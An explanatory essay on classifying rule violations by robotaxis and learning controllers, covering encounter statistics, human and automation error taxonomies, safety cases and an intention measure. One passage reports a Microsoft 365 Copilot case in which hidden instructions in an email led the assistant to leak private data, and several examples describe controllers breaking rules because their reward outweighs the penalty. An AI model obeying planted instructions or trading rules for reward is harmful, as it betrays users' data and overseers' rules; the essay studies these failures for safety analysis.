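Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, and the usual counts come from bus drivers and bus cameras. Both record the cars that pass but generally not the cars that stop, so the counts give violations per bus or per day. Comparing human drivers with learned controllers requires violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

If a camera records two illegal passes of a school bus in a day, the violation rate depends on how many drivers met the bus with its stop arm out. The rate is 10% if 20 drivers did and 1% if 200 did. The encounter count that NHTSA requested from Waymo would supply that number for Waymo's cars but not for human drivers.

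Encounters also differ in difficulty. The first driver to arrive can choose whether to pass, but a driver behind a car that has already stopped may be unable to. A fair comparison would match Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same position on the same kind of road.

### What 300 clean encounters can establish

Suppose Waymo tests a fix and its cars stop correctly at 300 school buses in a row. If the chance of a breach at each encounter is p, and the encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no breach in n encounters is

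(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest breach rate p still plausible at 95% confidence, we set the probability of seeing no breaches, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05. With n = 300, p is 0.0099, or about 1%. For large n, p is always close to 3/n, so statisticians call this the rule of three.

A rate of 1% would be serious for a large fleet. If 4,000 cars each met one stopped bus a week, they would illegally pass about 40 buses a week. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 encounters without a breach. One breach in the first 300 encounters would raise the upper limit on the rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

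A crash rate based on only a few crashes can be too high or too low. Teoh and colleagues found three Waymo crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% higher than that of human drivers, but the confidence interval ran from 62% lower than the human rate to 3.7 times that rate. In Waymo's later and much larger sample, the rate of injury crashes with cyclists was 86% lower than that of human drivers.

### One release in thousands of cars

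The rule of three assumes that encounters are independent. That is a reasonable approximation for 300 different human drivers, but not for robotaxis that share software. If the 300 encounters took place at 30 bus stops, ten at each, and the cars always behaved the same way at a given stop, there were only 30 independent trials. The upper limit on the breach rate then rises from 1% to 9.5%.

Failures cluster for the same reason. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026) gives a harmless example, and the seven cars that entered closed freeway lanes on 18 May may be a more serious one. If the seven entries were independent, the expected number in a similar period would be between about 3 and 14. If they were a single event involving seven cars, the range would be from almost none to about 39.

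The cars in a fleet share software, so a fault in it affects all of them, as in the recall that Miller (2026) covers in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. A successful fix also reaches every car, whereas human drivers cannot all be corrected at once.

Each new release also makes the old mileage less informative. Waymo's comparison pools all its software versions, partly because smaller samples would give less certain results. Suppose a new release had doubled the injury crash rate for the last 10 million of the 271.3 million miles. The overall rate would have risen from 0.67 to about 0.69 per million miles, and the reduction would still have rounded to 82%. An analyst looking only at the new release would see, on average, about 13 injury crashes instead of 7, and could easily mistake the difference for chance.

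A fleet's driving record from before a software update can be almost worthless for judging whether the updated software follows a specific rule. Waymo's August 2025 release introduced a school-bus fault that no number of earlier miles could have revealed.

### Recording near misses and broken rules

Researchers can learn about a fleet's safety faster if they count other events as well as crashes. Reed (2022) proposed this for low-speed automated vehicles in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a report for the British government published by the transport research company TRL. Reed noted that early fleets would be too small to learn much from crash counts alone, since a death or serious injury occurs only about once in 13 million miles of driving in Great Britain.

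The proposal has seven categories: collisions, near-collisions, safety-critical events, proximity conflicts, non-conflict critical incidents, safety-relevant violations and road rule violations. Collisions have five levels of severity, from brushing a kerb to serious injury or death. A near-collision is any situation in which the vehicle or another road user has to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre.

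Under this scheme, an operator would record every time a robotaxi passed a school bus, even if nobody had to get out of the way. Reed also wanted the records to show whether an event put people at risk, to distinguish passing a bus near children from a violation on an empty street.

Reed drew on an American study that monitored 100 cars for a year and recorded 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 lesser incidents. Changes are much easier to detect with the larger counts, because the margin of error on the rate is about 24% with 69 independent events and about 2% with 8,295.

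Reed would treat a lesser event as a leading measure, or early warning, of crashes only if it is statistically associated with police-reported collisions. Reed also cautions that minor and severe accidents may have very different causes. Human drivers in the study of 100 cars had about 120 lesser incidents for every crash, but the ratio may be different for robotaxis. A fleet might have thousands of harmless parking violations for every crash, or it might enter closed lanes only a handful of times before killing a worker.

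## Human error categories and their transfer to machines

A count of lesser events is more useful if it also records why each one happened. A driver who doesn't notice a stop sign needs a different remedy from one who notices it and drives on. Psychologists and engineers have sorted human failures by cause since at least the 1960s, and several have tried to do the same for machines. The human categories depend on what a person knew, intended and had practised, so anyone who applies them to a machine has to decide what counts as its knowledge or intention.

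### Rasmussen's three levels of control

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished three levels at which people control their actions. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of 60 years of research on human error, summarises them.

At the skill-based level, people carry out well-learned patterns of movement quickly and without conscious control. An experienced driver keeps a car in its lane this way while talking to a passenger. Errors at this level involve force, position or timing, such as turning the wheel a little too far.

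At the rule-based level, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule. For example, a driver sees an amber light and stops if there is room. This goes wrong if the driver misreads the situation or recalls the wrong procedure.

At the knowledge-based level, the person has no rule to apply and must reason from an understanding of how things work. A driver who comes to a flooded road at night may have to estimate the depth, think about what water does to an engine, and choose between waiting and turning back. Errors at this level include pursuing the wrong goal, such as getting home on time.

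The level depends on the person as well as the task. A learner may have to think through each step of a hill start, while an experienced driver does it automatically. If both stall the car, an explanation would help only the learner, who may have misunderstood the clutch. The experienced driver's foot probably just moved too fast.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

James Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, classifies errors by intention. Reason, a British psychologist, asks three questions about an act:

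1. Did the person intend to act at all? If not, the act was involuntary and doesn't count as an error.
2. Did the action go as planned? If not, it was a slip, in which the person did something else, or a lapse, in which memory failed.
3. Did the plan achieve its aim? If not, it was probably a mistake, meaning that the plan itself was inadequate.

In 1982, a bus driver in Wales tried to drive a double-decker under a low railway bridge. The bridge sheared off the top deck, and six people died. The driver usually drove that route in a single-decker, and told the inquest that "it was not in my mind" that this bus was a double-decker. James Reason calls this a strong habit intrusion, in which a person carries on with a familiar routine although something has changed. About 40% of absent-minded slips are strong habit intrusions.

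Mistakes can be rule-based or knowledge-based, following Rasmussen's levels. In a rule-based mistake, a person misapplies a good rule, applies a bad one or fails to apply a good one.

Violations are a separate group. In a deliberate violation, the person knows the rule and chooses to break it, usually without meaning any harm. Reason divided these violations into four types by motive or circumstance. The table gives a driving example of each category.

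| Category | What happens | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The action differs from the plan | Pressing the accelerator instead of the brake |
| Lapse | Memory fails | Forgetting to turn the headlights back on after a stop at night |
| Rule-based mistake | The person uses the wrong rule, or the right one in the wrong place | Keeping a two-second gap on ice, where it is far too short |
| Knowledge-based mistake | The person reasons wrongly in a new situation | Misjudging the depth of a flooded road |
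| Routine violation | Breaking the rule has become a habit, often a tolerated one | Rolling through the same stop sign every morning |
| Optimising violation | The person breaks the rule for enjoyment or another personal goal | Speeding on an empty road for the thrill |
| Necessary violation | The person can't do the job without breaking the rule | Speeding to meet a delivery schedule that is impossible at legal speeds |
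| Exceptional violation | The person breaks the rule once, in unusual circumstances | Running a red light to get an injured passenger to hospital |

Many of these errors can look the same from outside. A driver who runs a stop sign may have pressed the wrong pedal, forgotten that the junction had changed, or made a habit of not stopping there. Classifying the error therefore requires evidence of what the driver intended, which a video of the car may not provide.

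The severity of an error's outcome does not indicate its category. Someone who turns on the kettle instead of the toaster makes the same type of error as an operator who moves the wrong control in a power station. Reason warns that an ordinary slip can cause a fatal accident, although managers, journalists and lawyers tend to assume that the cause was an enormous blunder.

### The driver questionnaire of 1990

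In *Errors and Violations on the Roads* (1990), Reason, Manstead and colleagues tested whether errors and violations are distinct. They asked 520 drivers how often they did each of 50 kinds of bad driving, on a scale from never to nearly all the time. These included absent-minded slips, errors of judgement and deliberate rule-breaking.

They then used a statistical method to group answers that rise and fall together across drivers. If people who often speed also tend to follow too closely, but are no more likely than others to miss a pedestrian, the method would put speeding and close following in one group and missing pedestrians in another.

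The answers formed three main groups: violations, dangerous errors and relatively harmless lapses. Older drivers reported fewer violations than younger ones, but not fewer errors. Men reported more violations and fewer harmless lapses than women. Reason and colleagues concluded that violations have social and motivational causes, while errors come from how people process information.

The study supports the split between errors and violations, but its three factors don't separate rule-based from knowledge-based mistakes, or routine violations from necessary ones. It also relies on what drivers noticed, remembered and were willing to admit. Drivers usually know when they are speeding but may never learn that they failed to see a pedestrian. Answers about errors and violations could therefore follow different patterns even if the underlying causes were similar.

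The method also needs drivers who differ from one another, so it couldn't separate errors from violations in a fleet of cars that all run the same software.

### From the driver to the organisation

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) has four levels and extends Reason's categories beyond the person who made the error. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it for aviation accidents, and investigators have since adapted it for railways, shipping, mining and health care.

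Suppose a taxi driver runs a red light at the end of a 14-hour shift:

- **Unsafe acts** cover what the driver did. HFACS divides these into errors (of skill, decision or perception) and violations (routine or exceptional).
- **Preconditions for unsafe acts** cover the driver's condition and surroundings, here fatigue.
- **Unsafe supervision** covers the manager who planned a 14-hour shift.
- **Organisational influences** cover the company's resources, culture and procedures, such as a decision to employ too few drivers.

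The remedy depends on the level. Fining the driver deals only with the unsafe act, and the next driver on a 14-hour shift will be just as tired.

A classification is only useful for comparing accidents if different people apply it in the same way. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

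Suppose two raters each label 80% of acts as errors and 20% as violations. If they assigned these labels at random, they would still agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of acts. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is only 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38.

The evidence on the reliability of HFACS is mixed. Wiegmann and Shappell reported a kappa of about 0.7 for commercial aviation accidents, which researchers usually consider good. But Olsen and Shorrock (2010) found that the Australian Defence Force's version was unreliable when air traffic controllers used it to classify incidents. Wiegmann and Shappell were assessing their own system, so the second result may be a better guide to how reliably other people can use it, though it concerns a modified version.

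Raters could agree closely and still be wrong. For example, if an accident report leaves out whether a driver saw the red light, two raters may both assume that the driver did.

### A taxonomy of automation failure

Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson, who study how operators cope when automation goes wrong, proposed a taxonomy of automation failure in 2023. They thought experiments relied too much on simple failures, such as a function that suddenly stops working. They reviewed three aviation incidents to show that real failures are more complicated.

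van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, summarise the categories. An elementary failure affects an isolated part of the automation, as when it loses power. A systemic failure comes from the way equipment, logic and functions work together. For example, a system may follow its program correctly but act on data from a broken sensor. A human-automation interaction breakdown happens when people can't tell what the automation is doing, perhaps because it has entered a hidden mode.

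Skraaning and Jamieson put human and organisational slips and misconceptions in a separate category from the failures that automation causes. This category includes switching a system off by accident and giving operators too little training.

The taxonomy classifies mechanisms in the machine and in its interaction with people. The systemic category is the most useful addition for learned controllers because it includes failures that happen without any component breaking. Waymo's school-bus fault, in which new predictions made an unchanged feature unsafe, would fit this category.

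Kanaan and Donmez applied the categories to 93 failures from experiments on automated driving. They classed 82 as interaction breakdowns and found only two studies with a systemic failure. This shows that the taxonomy can reveal a gap in research, but not that it explains accidents or helps prevent them. Skraaning and Jamieson have begun simulator studies in nuclear process control to find out whether systemic failures make operators' work harder.

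Some of the categories overlap. A hidden mode counts as an interaction breakdown, but hidden faults in a system's logic count as systemic. Skraaning and Jamieson distinguish them by intent, since designers usually create modes on purpose and logic faults by accident. That distinction would be hard to apply to a trained network, because nobody writes its modes or its logic.

In her response to the taxonomy, Chiou doubts that it will directly improve our understanding of how to prevent failures, but thinks it could help people identify hazards when they test systems. She also worries that its wording could lead others to blame operators. Skraaning and Jamieson changed some of the wording in a later version.

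### Rasmussen's levels applied to automation

van Paassen and colleagues made the most direct attempt to transfer a human scheme. They treat sensing and continuous control, such as an autopilot holding a heading, as the machine's skill-based level. At its rule-based level, the machine checks whether certain conditions hold and then starts a programmed action.

Their main example is MCAS, the software on Boeing's 737 MAX that contributed to two fatal crashes. It was meant to push the aircraft's nose down if the wings were close to losing lift, a condition called a stall. The original version acted when three conditions held:

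1. A sensor reported that the nose was too high relative to the airflow.
2. The autopilot was off.
3. The flaps were fully retracted.

MCAS then trimmed the nose down for 8.5 seconds and repeated this for as long as the conditions held. In both crashes, the sensor was wrong. Boeing later added the conditions that two sensors agree to within 5.5 degrees and that MCAS has not already acted during the same event.

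A person watching the sensor could have found the fault by reasoning at Rasmussen's knowledge-based level. The sensor had indicated a stall since the start of the flight, yet the aircraft had accelerated and climbed normally. A stalled aircraft can't do that, so the sensor had to be wrong. MCAS couldn't draw this conclusion because it had no model of flight. Boeing's fix added more rules, which will work only in situations the designers foresaw.

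From this comparison, van Paassen and colleagues derive four classes of failure:

| Class | What goes wrong | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | A sensor, calculation, data link or actuator fails | On Qantas flight 72, the electronics sent some data with the wrong label |
| Design | The automation works as built, but against the user's goals or in a situation nobody foresaw | When a 737 MAX lost cabin pressure, its cockpit door opened automatically and blocked a lavatory door |
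| Coordination | People can't observe, understand or control what the automation does | A car brakes for no visible reason, and the driver has no quick way to override it |
| Systemic | Several automated functions, the environment and the operators interact badly | On a Turkish Airlines flight, one system cut engine power while another held the flight path, and the aircraft stalled |

These classes cover the machine, its designers and its interaction with operators. Basic failures resemble Rasmussen's skill-based errors, and design failures resemble his rule-based errors. Coordination and systemic failures describe relations between several people or machines, which Rasmussen's levels don't cover.

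An accident can also belong to more than one class. Van Paassen and colleagues say that the Qantas case combined a basic failure with a flaw in the algorithm's design. They class unexplained braking as a coordination failure, but note that the underlying fault is often in the sensors or the machine learning that interprets camera images. Two investigators could reasonably label the same accident differently. The accidents illustrate the classes, but van Paassen and colleagues did not test whether independent raters would agree on them or whether designers would find more faults by using them.

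One standard for successful automation is that its operators have a real chance of controlling the outcome. This is difficult to apply to a driverless robotaxi, which has no operator on board. A remote agent has some influence and the company has more, but neither controls the car from moment to moment.

They considered only the skill-based and rule-based levels because, in 2024, they saw no sign that self-driving systems reasoned about their situation and goals. That assumption is becoming less certain, because the driving model that Dagda and colleagues trained in 2026 learned to write explanations as well as steer. However, writing explanations doesn't prove that the model used them to choose its driving commands.

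### Classifying the work of designers and companies

Even if a machine has no intentions, an investigator can still classify the decisions of the people who built it. In *Deploying AI*, Cummings argues that automation replaces human errors in operation with human errors in coding, and that maintaining an AI system matters as much as creating it. She draws on her time as a senior safety adviser at NHTSA to make a similar argument about human error in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum).

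Cummings (2018), in *Informing Autonomous System Design*, used Rasmussen's levels to help designers decide which tasks to give to people and which to machines. Her later taxonomy for AI hazard analysis (2024) starts from Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each of an organisation's defences is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

Cummings adds four slices for AI: oversight, design, maintenance and testing. All four cover work done by developers, companies or regulators, so an investigator doesn't have to decide what the machine "knew". For example, if an update introduces a fault that the company's tests miss, the investigator would look for holes in both maintenance and testing.

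She illustrates the taxonomy with real road accidents. These examples show how to use it, but they don't test whether investigators would agree on the slices or whether the results would prevent further accidents. The categories are also broad. Almost any software fault that reaches the road has passed through testing, so a finding of "inadequate testing" means little unless it specifies which test was missing and why.

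Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, built categories from a single accident instead of adapting an existing scheme. He reanalysed the public investigation reports on the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and grouped the sources of risk as structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (concerning what people knew) and cultural. One crash isn't enough to show whether these categories would cover other accidents.

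### Incidents involving AI agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework for analysing incidents involving software agents that carry out tasks such as shopping or programming. It covers system factors (such as training data), contextual factors (such as a malicious web page) and cognitive errors, which are failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action. Ezell and colleagues use these cognitive terms to describe an agent's behaviour and suggest hypotheses, without assuming that the agent has a humanlike mind.

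They applied the framework to one real case, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They couldn't tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the instructions from a genuine request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. In a person, the first would be a mistake and the second a deliberate violation.

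To answer such questions, Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep logs of what the agent received and did, along with any reasoning it wrote down. They caution that this written reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. If an agent wrote "this instruction is malicious", that would be good evidence against a failure of observation, but an agent could also notice that an instruction is malicious without writing it down.

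### Criticism of "human error"

Read and colleagues argue that safety researchers should stop treating human error as a cause of accidents. They cite the widely repeated claim that human error causes 94% of serious road crashes. The claim comes from NHTSA, which assigned 94% of crashes to the driver. People can use such figures to justify replacing drivers with automation, but the figures don't show how many of the crashes a clearer sign or a better junction would have prevented.

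They mainly object that investigators stop once they have found an error. During the Second World War, B-17 bomber pilots kept retracting the landing gear by mistake instead of the flaps. An investigator could have recorded this as pilot error and recommended more training. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two switches were identical and next to each other, so he attached a small rubber wheel to one and a wedge to the other. Later work found many more "pilot errors" that were really problems of cockpit design.

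Hindsight makes it easier to stop an investigation too soon. An investigator who knows that a crash followed can pick out the decision that led to it, but the person who made that decision saw several possible outcomes and had limited time and information. People also assign more blame for the same act when its consequences are worse.

Error categories tend to direct attention to the people closest to the accident. Drivers and pilots work under detailed written rules, so their deviations are easy to identify. A manager who saves money on staff looks like someone making a reasonable compromise, though a driver who speeds to keep to a timetable is compromising too. HFACS includes managers, but Read and colleagues don't count it as a true systems method, because methods of its kind generally cover only the organisation. A regulator or an outside supplier could be left out.

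They also point out that an accident can happen without any error. Workers constantly adjust to time pressure and unexpected problems, and these adjustments usually keep things running. Over time, many small, sensible adjustments can move the whole system past its safe limits, a process that a list of error types does not cover.

Read and colleagues recommend replacing "error" and "violation" with neutral words such as "decision" and "action", and using methods that analyse the system as a whole. In one of these methods, STAMP, analysts identify the controls that should have kept a system safe and examine why they didn't. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) also argues for analysing AI hazards at the level of the whole system, and says that researchers have done surprisingly little to formalise this.

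### What the categories are good for

The main argument for keeping the categories is that they help people choose remedies. Reason gives an example from British railways, where a small number of signals accounted for a large share of the cases in which trains passed a red signal. This suggested that hard-to-see signals were more to blame than careless drivers. If so, moving the signals would do more good than disciplining the drivers. But if the drivers had seen the signals and passed them to keep to a timetable, moving the signals would achieve little.

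A whole-system analysis still has to make this distinction. It might find that the signal, the timetable and the driver's training all contributed, but the railway would need to know whether drivers saw the signal before deciding which to change first.

Read and colleagues accept some of this. They say error taxonomies have helped people learn from near misses and design better equipment, and they support using some of the methods to predict errors while a system is still being designed. They also note that calling an act an unintentional error rather than a violation can protect someone from unfair blame.

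The disagreement is therefore mostly about when an investigation should end. Classing the Welsh bus driver's error as a slip makes clear that he didn't choose to take the risk and that a stricter rule about low bridges wouldn't have helped. It leaves open whether anything in the cab or on the approach to the bridge reminded drivers how tall their bus was.

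## Classifying the departures of a controller that keeps learning

Calling the Welsh bus driver's error a slip assumes that the driver had a plan, knew that a double-decker was too tall for the bridge, and would have been right to avoid the bridge in that bus on any other day too. All three assumptions may fail for a controller trained online. It has a reward but perhaps no plan, and its designers may never have given it the rule. The correct action can also change while the machine runs. When researchers halved the damping in a simulated robot's joints, torques that had been correct a moment earlier became wrong.

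Habits are also hard to define for a controller that keeps learning. A person's routine violation is a habit, but a policy that updates every few minutes might break a rule on Monday and obey it on Wednesday without anyone correcting it.

van Paassen and colleagues leave reasoning about goals to a machine's operators, or to its designers, who can act through software updates. If a controller updates itself, a change may take effect before any person has reviewed it. Robotaxis are easier to investigate because their policies usually stay fixed between releases, so an investigator can test the version that failed.

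### Safety cases for learning controllers

No error classification for controllers that keep learning seems to be in general use. The closest published work is on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Each condition in such an argument also suggests a way the controller could fail.

Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed four conditions. The network must compute the intended function or a safe part of it, behave predictably and repeatably, tolerate faulty inputs, and not produce hazardous outputs. "Repeatably" means that learning must not make a previously correct output wrong.

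That condition suggests adding a category that the human lists lack, for departures in situations the controller used to handle correctly. Waymo's school-bus fault, which arrived with a software release, would belong there. But a controller may also need to change an output that used to be right. If a road ices over and the car's sensors can't detect the ice, the car needs to brake earlier on the same sensor readings.

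Kurd and Kelly define a hazardous output as one outside a specified set or target function. The definition doesn't require an intention, but someone still has to specify the right outputs. They also suggest letting a network learn during development but not in use, so that later changes can't invalidate the safety argument.

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, consider systems that do keep learning in use. Their argument rests on four claims:

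- The system's current configuration is safe.
- When the system changes its behaviour in response to a reward or penalty, it introduces no new hazard.
- If it can't make a safe change, it can move safely to a fail-safe state.
- The fail-safe state is itself safe.

An investigator could sort failures by which of the four claims in Bragg and Habli's argument turned out to be false. A car that learns to follow too closely would contradict the claim about safe changes, and one that detects a fault but stops on a railway crossing would contradict the claim about failing safely. Bragg and Habli do not develop such a scheme, and they leave the evidence for the claims to later work.

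Aviation has struggled to define correct behaviour for adaptive controllers. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration had not certified any such controller for use in national airspace. Engineers instead worked out an aircraft's gains in advance for each flight condition, so that they could test every set.

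Jacklin reviewed 25 kinds of evidence expected under the aviation software standard DO-178B and judged six harder to provide for adaptive systems. Four of the six concern what the software should do and how to test it. Jacklin describes the requirements for adaptive controllers as "only notionally known". Without a clear requirement, an investigator can't say whether an unexpected adjustment was an error.

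*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed process for assuring safety, which applies to a policy that engineers train before release. In its example, a simulated delivery vehicle must reach its goal on at least 60% of trips, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle on no more than 10% of trips. The trained vehicle met these targets in 500 random trials. In 250 trials that began near the obstacle, it reached the goal only 57.6% of the time and averaged 23.5 time steps in unsafe zones.

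The shortfall in reaching the goal is only six trips, which could easily be chance. The time spent in unsafe zones is more worrying. Even in the random trials, where the average was 15.5 steps, many trips could have exceeded 20.

Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the stage that sets the training and test plans. More training near obstacles might help, but the cause could also be the reward, which deducts only 0.1 points per step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. Classifying departures by cause would help the team decide whether to change the training or the reward. The process includes a log of erroneous behaviour that covers sequences of states, which would be a suitable place to record the classification.

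Some researchers do apply the human categories to learned robots. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) gives examples from models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. A robot that tends to do the wrong task makes a mistake, one that can't move from its starting pose has a lapse, and one that fails while trying to grasp an object makes a slip. These labels suit a study of how people perceive robots, because people see only the behaviour. They are less reliable for identifying causes, because a lapse means losing a correct plan, and a motionless robot may never have had one.

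### Four questions about five departures

The classification below is new, and nobody has tested whether independent raters would agree on it. It replaces "what did the driver intend?" with four questions, each of which points to a different remedy:

1. **Was the rule represented** in the policy, the reward or a safety filter? If not, engineers need to add it.
2. **Was the situation recognised?** If not, they need to improve perception or prediction.
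3. **Was a compliant action available?** If not, they need to look at earlier decisions, such as the car's speed.
4. **Was the rule outweighed** by something else? If so, they may need to change the priorities.

An investigator should ask all four questions every time, because a departure can have more than one cause. The table applies them to three of Waymo's recalls, the simulated controller that blocked a slip road, and a hypothetical learner that runs a red light while exploring.

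| Departure | Represented? | Recognised? | Compliant action? | Outweighed? | Closest human category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on from a stopped school bus | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Rule-based mistake or deliberate violation |
| Passing signs for a closed ramp | Probably | No | Probably | No evidence | Rule-based mistake |
| Driving between cones into a closed lane | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Possibly | Rule-based mistake, deliberate violation or both |
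| Stopping on the slip road | No | Yes | Yes | No rule to outweigh | None |
| Running a red light while exploring | Yes, in the reward | Yes | Yes | Depends on the method | Slip or optimising violation |

The ramp signs are the clearest fit. Waymo reported that the cars didn't recognise them, much as a driver might misread a situation and so fail to apply a rule.

The school-bus fault fits two categories because it combined a wrong prediction with a wrong priority. A person who drove on because they mistakenly thought they were blocking the bus would have misapplied a good rule about clearing the way, while someone who knowingly put clearing the way above waiting for the bus would have committed a violation.

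Waymo's explanation doesn't settle how to classify the cars' driving between the cones. Even if the cars recognised the closure but gave something else more weight, they may not have made an error. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes rules with layers of exceptions, such as one that forbids a car from crossing a solid line except to pass a stalled vehicle with caution. A monitor with a similar exception for avoiding hazards could check whether driving between the cones was justified.

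None of the human categories fits the slip road case, because the controller did what it was rewarded for and broke no rule. In a commercial system, whoever chose average speed as the goal would have made the mistake, and van Paassen and colleagues would call it a design failure.

How to classify a departure made during exploration depends on how the controller explores. Consider a controller that normally brakes for red lights but accelerates through one. If it accelerated because it drew a random action, the departure resembles a slip, since the action differs from the one it rated best. The comparison is imperfect because the controller's designers included the randomness on purpose. If it accelerated because it gives a bonus to actions it has rarely tried, the bonus outweighed the rule.

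The reward can also penalize breaking a rule before the policy has learned to follow it. Early in training, a learner may run red lights because it has no data on the penalty. An engineer who checked only the reward would find the rule there and might raise the penalty, when the learner needs more practice in a simulator.

### Cases that change category

Further training can change the cause of a departure without changing how it looks. The planner that Smirnova and colleagues retrained originally had no information about traffic signs, so when it broke a speed limit, it had no representation of the rule. The retrained version receives the signs as inputs and stores the one in force, so it can apply a limit after passing the sign. If it speeds halfway through a zone, it may have lost the stored limit, which is close to a human lapse, or it may have kept the limit and failed to follow it.

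The slip-road controller could change category in the same way. Suppose its designers add a penalty for stopping on the slip road, and it still stops there because the reward for a higher average speed exceeds the penalty. Its behaviour would be the same, but its category would change from "not represented" to "outweighed".

An exploratory action can become a habit. Suppose a learner enters a closed lane at random, gains 60 points for the time saved and loses 50 as a penalty. Because it gained 10 points overall, it will tend to enter again. The first entry resembles a slip, but later entries resemble routine violations. If the penalty were 70 points, the same exploration would teach the learner to stay out.

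A controller that trains online keeps changing its policy, so a category applies only to the version that was running when the departure happened. To classify the departure, an investigator needs a copy of that version as well as the sensor logs. Without the copy, the investigator can only test a controller that has changed since the event.

### Changing the scene or the penalty

With that copy, an investigator can test what the behaviour depends on. In the closed-lane example, the car enters if the time saved is worth more than the penalty multiplied by the estimated chance of closure. The table shows how four versions of that car would respond to changes made one at a time. The lane saves 60 seconds, worth one point each, except where a column gives a different value.

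| Chance of closure and penalty | Original scene | Cones in full view | Penalty of 80 points | Lane saves only 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 70 points | Enters | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| 5%, 70 points | Enters | Stays out | Enters | Enters |
| 100%, 20 points | Enters | Enters | Stays out | Stays out |
| 100%, no penalty | Enters | Enters | Stays out | Enters |

All four cars enter the lane in the original scene, but each responds differently to the changes. The car that estimates a 5% chance of closure has a recognition problem, and only a clearer view keeps it out. The car with a 20-point penalty gives the rule too little weight, and the car with no penalty has no rule. For the car that estimates an 80% chance of closure, each change is enough to keep it out, so its uncertainty and its modest penalty both contributed to its entry. A real network's responses would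 be less clear-cut, and an investigator would have to repeat each test many times.

Changing the penalty, unlike changing the scene, usually means retraining the policy, which produces a different controller. The Gigaflow policy is an exception because it receives its penalty weights as inputs, so an investigator could raise the weight for red lights and rerun the same junction with the same policy.

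*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a way to test driving policies by editing recorded scenes. The researchers remove a pedestrian from a scene and measure how far the car's planned path over the next 2.5 seconds moves. They also measure how far it moves when they change only the lighting. A policy that uses the pedestrian and ignores the lighting should change its plan much more when they remove the pedestrian.

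A separate object detector, used to check the edits, found the pedestrian in all the original images, 8.5% of those with the pedestrian removed, and 89.9% of those with new lighting. The pedestrian may therefore have become harder to see in about a tenth of the relit images, and some of the change in the plans for those images could be a reasonable response.

### A numerical test for intention

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, go further and try to measure evidence of intention. They begin with an event, such as hitting a pedestrian, and calculate its probability under three policies: the car's own, the one most likely to cause the event, and the one least likely to. The intention quotient is

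ρ = (P_car − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The quotient is 1 if the car behaves like the policy most likely to hit the pedestrian, and 0 if it behaves like the one least likely to. The difference P_max − P_min, called the scope of agency, measures how much the car's choices could affect the outcome. If this difference is small, the quotient is not very informative.

They tested the method on a simulated car that hit a pedestrian at a crossing, where the road was slippery and a parked truck blocked the view. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope of agency was 0.18, below their minimum of 0.5, so they drew no conclusion. They then varied how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. Over 21 scenes, including the original, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the scope of agency reached 0.50. Because the quotient was above their threshold of 0.75, they concluded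 there was evidence of intention.

Two other controllers in the same accident scored 0.14, which counted as evidence against intention, and 0.53, which was still inconclusive after 100 scenes. With an upper threshold of 0.5, the second controller would have counted as acting intentionally. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) restates the method more cautiously, saying that with enough agency "we may be able to draw conclusions".

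A car can also score highly without detecting the pedestrian. Suppose the chance of a collision is 5% if the car brakes, 95% if it accelerates and 80% if it holds its speed. A car that fails to detect the pedestrian and holds its speed scores (0.80 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05), or 0.83, above the threshold. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't establish what the agent believes, so they claim only incomplete evidence of intention.

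The quotient also doesn't distinguish an aim from a side effect. A car that always enters a closed lane to save time has a quotient of 1 for entering it, the same as a car trained to seek out closed lanes. Removing the time saving would tell them apart, because only the second car would still enter.

### Sensitivity and intent

One objection to all these tests is that they measure sensitivity, not intent. A thermostat turns on the heating at a different temperature when someone moves the dial, but nobody concludes that it intends to warm the room. Similarly, if a car stays out of a closed lane when the penalty rises, the test shows that its behaviour depends on the penalty, but not whether it knew the rule.

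That is enough for repairing the car. The tests directly address whether better cameras or a higher penalty would have kept the car out, which is what an engineer choosing between them needs to know.

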